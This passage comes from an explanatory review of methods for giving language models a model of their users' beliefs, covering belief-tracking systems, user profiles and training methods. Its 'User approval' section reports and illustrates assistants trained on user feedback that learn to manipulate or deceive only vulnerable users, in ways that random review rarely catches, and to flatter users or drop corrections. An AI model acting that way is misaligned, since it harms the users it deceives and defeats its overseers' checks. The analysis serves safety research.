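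On false-belief questions from BigToM, the benchmark with Noor's story, the filter raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 56% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 71%. GPT-4 scored 92% with the filter and 93% without it. On ToMi, a large set of Sally-Anne stories, the filter raised GPT-4's accuracy from 74% to 88%.

The two prompts have to be separate. When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into one prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 51% on BigToM, often answering with the true state of the world. When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5 reached 96%. Most of its remaining errors therefore came from deciding what the character knew, which models also did badly at in *OmniToM*.

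A filter can only delete text, which limits its use in an assistant. The Python user didn't miss an event, and the fact that contradicts their belief is in the model's weights, where no prompt can remove it. Real messages also leave out most of what a person knows, so the model has to add information too. On 30 questions about everyday texts such as blog posts, GPT-3.5 sometimes filled in something sensible (a person who hadn't replied to a message may have been busy with schoolwork), but in one case it made up the whole premise.

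### A graph for each person

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes SymbolicToM, a system that stores beliefs outside the model. It keeps one graph of what is true and separate graphs of what each person believes, including what they believe about each other's beliefs.

In their example, Alice leaves celery in a basket and walks out of the room. Bob, who is still there, moves it to a box. If an arrow means "is in", the graphs at the end look roughly like this:

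| Graph | Contents |
|---|---|
| What is true | celery → box → room ← Bob |
| What Bob believes | celery → box → room ← Bob |
| What Alice believes | celery → basket → room ← Bob |
| What Bob thinks Alice believes | celery → basket → room ← Bob |
| What Alice thinks Bob believes | celery → basket → room ← Bob |

The program builds the graphs one sentence at a time. When Bob moves the celery, it adds the new link to the true graph and looks for everyone with a path to that link. Bob is connected to it through the room, but Alice has left. The program then updates only the graphs in which everyone involved witnessed the move, so the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes does not change. To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program selects that graph, retrieves the story sentences it came from, and asks a language model "Where is the celery?", a question that no longer requires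 reasoning about anyone's mind.

This raised GPT-4's accuracy on two sets of longer stories from 58% and 62% to 100%. But the number of belief graphs grows quickly. Five characters need 25 graphs for beliefs about beliefs, and 125 for one more level.

The rule for finding witnesses is also crude. Sclar and colleagues point out that someone who is in the USA doesn't see everything that happens there. A user who has a file open, likewise, may not have read it. An assistant would often have to guess, and these graphs can't mark a link as a guess because each link is either present or absent.

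### Several hypotheses about one person

Later methods give each possible belief a probability. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates a few things a person might have seen, believed or wanted, and estimates how likely each is given the others. A program combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

One of the test stories is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM first models only the state of the roses, what Kavya might have seen, and what she might believe, and gives a 50% probability that she thinks they are fresh. It then adds her goal and action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she thinks are damaged, so her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

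AutoToM decides whether to add something by calculating a utility:

utility = −*H* − *α* × (number of mental variables)

Here *H* is the entropy of the answer, which is 0.693 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The second term is a small penalty for complexity. If the utility is too low, the program adds another variable or an earlier event from the story. With GPT-4o as the language model, AutoToM averaged 81% on five benchmarks, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone.

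This formula makes AutoToM stop when it is confident, even if it is wrong. That may be harmless in a multiple-choice test, where one answer is always correct. But an assistant sometimes needs to recognize that two readings of the user are still possible, so that it can ask which one is right. It is worth checking whether AutoToM's probabilities are calibrated, because the accuracy of its top answers doesn't measure calibration.

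*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes thought-tracing, a method that keeps four hypotheses about a person, written in ordinary sentences. After each action, a language model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-step scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program then scales the ratings so that they add up to 1.

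Suppose the Python user writes a loop that goes through a list from the start to reach its hundredth item, when `items[99]` would do. With invented ratings, the calculation might be:

| Hypothesis | Rating of the loop | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks lists are linked lists | 90% | 50% |
| Is practising loops | 50% | 28% |
| Wants code that also works on other data types | 30% | 17% |
| Knows lists are arrays and wants speed | 10% | 6% |

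When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the program replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. It rewords hypotheses if they become too similar. At the end, the model writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses at each step.

Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on reworded Sally-Anne stories from 60% to 76%, slightly above the 73% of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at its highest setting. But while GPT-4o's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 39% to 85%, its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 81% to 68%. Some of the gain probably came from assuming more often that people are mistaken. This tendency was stronger in o1, which scored 97% on false beliefs and 49% on true ones. An assistant with this tendency would explain things its users already know.

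A hypothesis can also predict what someone does without being their real reason, as Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) note in *Recon*.

### From observation to action in UserHarness

The methods so far mostly concentrate on what a person believes. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, link beliefs to what the person saw beforehand and does afterwards. For Kavya, the steps are:

1. The environment changes. A monkey damages the roses.
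2. Kavya observes part of the environment. She doesn't see the monkey or the damage.
3. Her belief follows from her observations. She has no new evidence, so she still thinks the roses are fresh.
4. Her belief and her intention lead to an action. She wants a beautiful bouquet, so she uses these roses.
5. Her action changes the environment. The bouquet now contains damaged roses, and the cycle starts again.

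Fixed rules update a person's belief when they see a change and leave it alone when they miss one. A message affects only the people who receive it. A language model translates the story into facts that the rules can use. The program then builds a record of the steps and checks which answer is consistent with it. The model audits the result but is instructed to accept an answer unless it finds a definite contradiction. If the rules can't produce an answer, the model gives its own.

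The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In the middle column, the model had similar rules in its prompt but had to keep track of everything itself:

| Model | Direct question | Rules in the prompt | UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 37.6% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 50.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 79.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 95.6% |

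The rules alone were not enough, and the smaller models in particular needed a program to apply them. UserHarness also used little model output, fewer than 200 tokens per question.

However, an 8-billion-parameter model did suspiciously well, nearly matching GPT-5.4, so Qian and colleagues removed the language model. The rules alone scored 100% on ToMi and between 86% and 94% on three other benchmarks. They averaged 93% across these four, compared with 95% when Qwen3-32B was included. They failed only on BigToM, whose stories are more varied, scoring 7% against Qwen's 95%.

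The researchers had also refined the rules on the test questions, though without looking at the answers. The high scores therefore show that someone who has read these stories can write rules that solve most of them, but they are weak evidence that the rules would work on a new kind of story. Qian and colleagues similarly warn that some benchmarks may overestimate models' theory of mind.

In another UserHarness test, models could overrule the program whenever they disagreed with it. Accuracy fell for every model tested, because many of the program's answers that they rejected were right. This is a reason to limit a model's power to rewrite the record when the rules are reliable. All the "users" in these tests are characters. In a real conversation, the rules would be less reliable, because nobody can write a rule for everything a user may have read or forgotten.

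### A switch inside the network

Steele and colleagues found that ordinary models develop separate routers for beliefs and facts without being designed to. Satyam Kumar and Saurabh Jha deliberately build in a router, the Meta-Cognitive State Router, which they describe in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

The router adds two small components to a language model, one for questions about beliefs and one for questions about reality. A gate computes a value *g* between 0 and 1 from the model's last activations *h*, and uses it to mix their outputs:

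*g* = σ(*W·h* + *b*)

output = *g* × (belief component) + (1 − *g*) × (reality component)

The function σ converts any input to a number between 0 and 1, and training determines the values of *W* and *b*. If *g* is 0.9, the output comes mostly from the belief component.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to give the right answer and to set *g* to 1 for belief questions and 0 for others, with a weight of 0.75 on the gate's errors. The second uses reinforcement learning. A right answer scores 3 points on a belief question and 1 point on any other, and a wrong answer loses half a point.

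Kumar and Jha report 99.84% accuracy on SimpleToM, a set of short stories with questions about what someone knows, what they will do and whether their behaviour is reasonable. They don't name the base model, give the number of test questions, or report results without the router. Ordinary fine-tuning on SimpleToM might have done as well. They also compare their result with other models' scores on BigToM and FANToM, which are different tests.

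The labels for the gate are a more basic problem. Kumar and Jha count a question as being about beliefs if it contains a word such as "aware", "know", "think" or "believe". "Do you know how CPython stores a list?" would count as a belief question. "Where will Sally look for the chocolate?" would count as a question about reality, even though the answer depends on what Sally believes. If the model gets such questions right, its reality component must be using beliefs too, so the two components don't separate beliefs from reality as their names suggest.

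Even a perfect gate would record only what kind of question the model is answering. It wouldn't store what the user believes in a form anyone could read or correct.

### A second agent with a written profile

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between an agent that writes code and another that keeps track of the user. The coding agent can consult the user-tracking agent during a session, for example when an instruction is vague, and tells it to update its memory after the session.

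That memory has three levels: complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile in a structured text format. An example profile describes a senior backend developer who likes concise replies, prefers questions at the start, and wants type annotations on everything. The second agent attaches a confidence score to each suggestion it makes.

The researchers tested this on 500 real software problems with vague instructions. Each simulated user had one of 15 profiles taken from real developers, and the agent could look at earlier sessions with the same user. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the pair of agents solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for a standard coding agent. In a preliminary run on 100 problems, a single agent that did both jobs solved 27.2%. This is some of the most direct evidence for separating the user model from the main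 task, though Zhou and colleagues didn't develop the single agent further.

It's less clear what the profile contributed. An automated test decided whether each problem was solved, and such tests don't check branch names or commit messages, which many of the recorded preferences concern. But some simulated users answered only the agent's first question, or refused to answer questions during the work, and an agent that knew this could ask its most important question first. The standard agent solved 51.9% of problems on a similar benchmark whose simulated users didn't have individual habits, which suggests that handling difficult users accounts for much of the difference. A user model is useful for this, but real developers may be more forgiving than the simulated ones.

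Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system on their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% after editing them. The study had no control group, and to protect privacy the researchers didn't collect the code or the conversations. The 86% acceptance rate therefore shows that the developers found most of the suggestions reasonable, but not that they saved time. It also doesn't show that the profiles were accurate, because a suggestion such as adding tests for a new function would suit many developers.

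The confidence scores seemed informative. In a sample of 50 suggestions, those that developers accepted typically scored 90% to 95%, while those they rejected often scored lower, such as 70%. But at an 86% acceptance rate, the sample would contain only about seven rejections.

In the volume that Alon and colleagues edited, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, which has had far more users (over 11,000). It introduces students on an online master's course at Georgia Tech to others with similar interests. Users often asked to change what it had recorded about them. In one example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as their current location.

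The researchers designed a second layer for SAMI to handle such complaints. It finds the step that went wrong, replaces "Seoul" with "Atlanta" in the record, and explains the change to the student. Loci could help when the user calls a recommendation bad without saying why. The 11,000 people used SAMI itself, so that figure isn't evidence of how well the new layer repairs mistakes.

### What can each record hold?

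For the Python user, a complete record would include their belief that lists are linked lists, the fact that this belief is false, and the possibility that the assistant misunderstood them. The table compares the designs on these points. None of the story studies had people correct the record, so for those designs the fourth column shows only what the format would allow.

| Design | The person believes X, and X is false | The assistant may be wrong about the person | Could the user correct it? | Extra cost |
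|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimToM | Yes, as two versions of the story | No | Yes, by editing the filtered version | One more prompt |
| SymbolicToM | Yes, as two graphs | No | Yes, by changing a link | More graphs for each person and level |
| AutoToM | Yes | Yes, as probabilities | Yes, but they would need to understand the model | Several model calls per question |
| Thought-tracing | Yes, in sentences | Yes, as weights | Yes, by rejecting a hypothesis | Model calls at every step |
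| UserHarness | Yes | No | Yes, by changing a step | Under 200 output tokens, plus writing the rules |
| Meta-Cognitive State Router | No | No | No | Training and two small components |
| ToM-SWE | Only as free text | Partly, as a score for each suggestion | Yes, by editing the profile | $0.17 on a session costing $1.08 |

AutoToM comes closest to holding all three parts, but it builds its record to answer one question about a story. ToM-SWE keeps its record from one session to the next, but its example profile has no field for whether something the user believes is true. A developer could combine the two by giving each entry a few more fields:

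| Field | Entry for the Python user |
|---|---|
| Claim | Python lists are linked lists |
| Probability that the user believes it | 95% |
| Probability that it is true | 0.1% |
| Evidence about the user | Stated in their first message |
| Has the assistant corrected it? | Not yet |

The figures are invented. The last field matters because the record should change once the user has read a correction. Otherwise, the assistant will keep explaining arrays to someone who now understands them. The evidence field would let the user see whether an entry came from something they said or from a guess.

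### Do stronger models still benefit?

SimToM did not improve GPT-4's score on BigToM, but UserHarness raised GPT-5.4's score by 23 points, so stronger models don't consistently need less help. The UserHarness result is hard to interpret because the system's rules fit the tests so closely. Labs have also released much stronger models since these studies.

SimToM, AutoToM and UserHarness reorganise information already in the prompt, and a good enough model could do that by itself. A profile can add information from earlier sessions, which no model can work out from the current message alone.

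The alternative to a profile is to let the model search the old sessions directly, and stronger models may get better at using them. Zhou and colleagues tested this too, with simulated users rating each agent from 1 to 5:

| Coding model | No history | Searches old sessions | Second agent with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.26 | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.62 |

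Searching old sessions barely improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rating, and it reduced the share of problems solved from 18.7% to 14.4%. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's rating about half as much as the second agent did. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a later model might do as well with the raw sessions as with a profile. The user would then lose a short text that they can read and correct, unless the developer kept the profile for that reason.

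## Can training teach a model to track its user?

A developer can train the model itself to track the user better, instead of keeping a separate record of the user. What the model learns depends on what the training rewards. Training can reward correct answers about beliefs, conversations that end well or a thumbs-up from the user. Each is a sign that the model has understood someone, but a model can learn to produce any of them without understanding the person.

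### Correct answers about beliefs

The simplest approach uses stories from false-belief tests as training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a story, a question and the right answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, usually after some reasoning, and a program rewards it for being right. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the attempts:

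advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question about Sally eight times and is right three times. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The right attempts then have an advantage of about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.7, so training makes the right attempts more likely. The program checks only the answer, so it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

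In *Explore Theory of Mind*, Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 80,000 questions from their story generator. The model's accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi's Sally-Anne stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs up to four levels deep. It rose only from 75% to 81% on BigToM and stayed near zero on FANToM, probably because FANToM's conversations are much longer than the training stories.

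When the generator assembled simple stories at random, all the characters ended up with the same beliefs in at least 78% of them. A model could answer questions about those stories by tracking the object and ignoring the people, so Sclar and colleagues had to favour stories in which the characters' beliefs differ.

Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning. The two methods did about equally well on belief questions (a 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on Hi-ToM with fine-tuning and 84.5% with reinforcement learning), but only fine-tuning reduced the models' scores on school maths almost to zero. The damage isn't inevitable, since the model that Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned lost only two points on a broad test of knowledge.

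### Did the models learn about beliefs or about the tests?

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on different combinations of three story sets. Training on false-belief questions about FANToM's conversations raised its score on those questions from 27% to 91.5%. But its score on listing who knew something in the same kind of conversation fell slightly, from 43% to 41%. On OpenToM, a story set not used in training, every trained version scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the original model.

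The results on Hi-ToM were stranger. Before training, the model did best on first-order questions. After training on first- to third-order questions, it got 73% of first-order questions right, 78% of second-order ones, 87% of third-order ones and 94% of fourth-order ones, which were not in its training data.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues found a likely explanation in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026). They had a language model propose simple rules for answering each test, then measured how often the rules were right. On Hi-ToM, one rule was right 95% of the time, and 99% of the time on third- and fourth-order questions. If the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the rule gives where the beans were when Nathan left, regardless of Emma and Jack. The model in the earlier study may have learned something similar, since it also did best on the deepest questions.

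Four of the eight tests they checked had shortcuts: Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM, its score on that test rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM dropped from 44% to about 35%. This conflicts with the large gain on Hi-ToM that Sclar and colleagues found with a different model. Hi-ToM is also a poor test of transfer, because a model can raise its score by finding the shortcut.

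Training on OpenToM, where the researchers found no shortcuts, gave better results:

| Training on OpenToM | Score on OpenToM | Score on ToMATO | Score on ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

ToMATO is the cleaner test of transfer because it consists of conversations and also passed the shortcut check. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 43 points on the test it trained on and by 3 points on ToMATO, so only a small part of the gain carried over.

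Zhong and colleagues also made small changes to the stories that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, these changes lowered accuracy by 17 points for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and by 8 points for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Reasoning seems to explain part of the difference, because a model that had to answer immediately during reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on the original stories.

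A model can also infer a belief correctly and still predict the wrong action. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) trained models to write a short rule before answering, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. Across five Qwen models and four tests, these models averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for models trained to reason freely.

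But the training rewarded any rule containing the word "if" as long as the answer was right, so a rewarded rule could be false or irrelevant. The gains were also largest on benchmarks where shortcuts exist, averaging 11 to 12 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi but only about 2 on OpenToM.

### Does this training help users?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the main character's name in the training stories with "I". They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on these stories, and trained another copy of Llama with reinforcement learning. All three models did better on standard belief tests. None was significantly better at helping simulated users with tasks such as maths, coding and editing, and the fine-tuned Llama's score on physics questions fell by 6.6 points.

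The results were more mixed in simulated counselling. GPT-4o's ratings improved, while both trained versions of Llama did significantly worse on ethics. Gong and colleagues also had 100 people discuss a problem of their choice, such as a job crisis, and rank replies from different versions. They concluded that the improvements were often too small for users to notice.

*BASIS* comes closer to what an assistant needs, because it rewards a model for inferring the beliefs of a mistaken user. In one example, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Such requests seem to be common. In a sample of real coding sessions, the researchers judged 47% of instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. Agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19%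 of those cases.

They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that combines four scores:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × profile + 0.4 × solution

The profile includes the user's expertise and preferences. On software tasks with ten turns of conversation, the model's score for inferring the user's belief rose from 41 to 49 out of 100, and its score for the solution rose from 26 to 34. Both scores also rose in the other three subject areas. However, the users were synthetic and a language model did the scoring. The only comparison is with the untrained model, so the results don't show whether learning to infer beliefs improved the solutions or whether training on solutions alone would have improved them as much.

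### The outcome of a whole conversation

Developers usually reward an assistant for single replies, which gives it little reason to ask a question, since a question completes nothing by itself. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply for how the conversation is likely to go afterwards. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times. The reward for the reply is

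average over continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another language model rates engagement.

Suppose a user writes "make this shorter", and the reward is 1 for a good final text, minus 0.1 for an extra exchange (invented figures, ignoring engagement). If the assistant guesses and seven of ten simulated conversations end well, guessing scores 0.7 on average. If it asks first and all ten end well, asking scores 0.9. A reward for the immediate reply would have favoured the guess. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. The original model also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request, while the trained model first asks about the user's preferences.

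Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on coding conversations, then tested it on a different task, answering questions of which some were ambiguous:

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 53% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |

After training, the model asked for clarification more often and was better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The difference between how often it asked in the two cases grew from 7 to 25 percentage points. But it asked needlessly in more than a quarter of the clear cases.

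In the study with real users, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It also saved time compared with a model that was only prompted to ask questions. One participant said the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given, so it still did not keep track of everything users told it.

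### Asking better questions

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, directly measure how much an assistant learns about its user, which a good outcome alone doesn't show. They start with a detailed description of an image that a simulated user wants, remove some of the details and turn the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant asks questions, writes its own description of the image and earns a reward equal to the share of hidden details it recovered. Some simulated users run out of patience early, so the assistant does better by asking the most useful questions first.

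Training Qwen3-8B this way also helped real people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants used the assistant to reproduce a reference image, across 456 sessions. With the trained model, they got closer to the image while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users which questions are worth asking. But the participants had a definite target, whereas many users don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft.

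Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, train the assistant to predict the user's response before it replies. It writes a draft, predicts what the user would say about it, and revises the draft if it predicts a complaint. The user sees only the final version. During training, a simulated user responds to every draft, including the discarded ones, and the model learns to make those responses more likely as predictions:

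prediction loss = −log P(user's actual response | conversation and draft)

Reinforcement learning also rewards the model for completing the task and slightly penalises it for the user's effort. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the same procedure without the prediction loss and 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On coding tasks, the prediction loss raised the score from 47.0% to 51.1%, and the user had to respond 8% fewer times.

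After training, the assistant asked fewer questions. They made up none of its actions in maths, 3% in coding and 33% in writing. When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep questions frequent, scores fell in all three areas. Asking less may therefore have suited these tasks, where the assistant could also learn from the user's response to a draft. It would suit tasks less well when the assistant can't undo its first attempt, such as sending an email.

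*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents (2025)* uses simulated conversations to select guesses about what people think. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. A model generates several guesses about each friend's state of mind, writes a reply based on each guess and simulates what happens next. It then trains on the guesses and replies that led to the best results. A false guess can also lead to a good result, so this method may make the model's guesses more useful without making them more accurate.

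### What a simulated user leaves out

A simulated user may respond in ways that real users wouldn't. In the maths tasks used by Zeng and colleagues, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant gives the right answer, so the assistant can infer from any reply that its answer was wrong. A real user who needs help with a problem usually can't provide that signal. The assistant and the simulated user were also both Qwen3 models, which may make the user's responses easier to predict. Zeng and colleagues say a study with real people is the most important next step.

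The two methods that improved results for real people were tested on writing and images. In those tasks, the user is the best judge of what they want, and the assistant mainly has to find out what that is. Helping the user who thinks Python lists are linked lists is different, because the assistant has to learn what the user wants without adopting their mistaken belief. Training with a simulated user who always has the correct specification gives the assistant no practice at keeping the two apart.

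### User approval

A developer could avoid simulations by training on real users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. To earn approval from many different people, an assistant has to work out what each one will like. This rewards the assistant for modeling its users accurately, but also for using what it learns against them.

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, and that they and everyone else approve of honest replies 70% of the time. With invented approval rates for manipulative replies, the assistant's options are:

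| Strategy | Approval from vulnerable users | Approval from everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 95% | 10% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 95% | 70% | 70.5% |

The assistant earns the most reward by manipulating only vulnerable users. With these figures, manipulation increases reward only if at least 71% of the targeted users are vulnerable, so training would favour a model that can identify them accurately. The average approval rate would hardly change, and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

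In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. These results show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens with real users, whose feedback may be less consistent.

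Less direct forms of approval could create a similar incentive. *CollabLLM* rewards engagement, as rated by a language model, and an assistant can be engaging by flattering the user. Zeng and colleagues' method revises any draft that it predicts the user will complain about. If the Python user is likely to object to being corrected, the assistant might remove the correction. The reward for completing the task discourages this when a program can check the result, as in coding, but no program can check whether someone was right to leave their job.

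### Training a model to allow for error

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that intent. By this standard, an assistant should normally take the Python user's request for an array seriously, even if it suspects they only want speed. To decide whether to depart from the request, it needs to know how likely its suspicion is to be right.

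Rewarding correct inferences doesn't by itself teach a model how confident to be in them. *BASIS* gives the same reward for a correct inference whether the model was 55% or 99% sure of it. A reward could instead depend on the probability that the model states. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the inference was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.27 when it states 95% and 0.21 when it states 70%, so it does better by stating the lower probability.

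The prediction loss used by Zeng and colleagues has the same property, because the model minimises it by giving each possible response its true probability. But the assistant generates only one predicted response and acts on it. If there is a 40% chance that the user will object to a draft, the prediction will leave out the objection about six times in ten, and the assistant will show the draft as if it expected no problem. Generating several predictions would keep more information about how likely each response is. Zeng and colleagues measured how closely the predictions matched users' responses, but not whether the model's probabilities were calibrated.

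No method here has been shown to improve both a model's accuracy about real users and its awareness that it may be wrong. The image assistant of Pranav M R and colleagues comes closest with real people, since it found out more about what they wanted while asking fewer questions. That suggests it had learned which information it most needed, but the reward didn't require it to estimate its chance of error. Tsvilodub and colleagues found both improvements in a flight-booking model that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, but they tested it on simulated users with very simple preferences.
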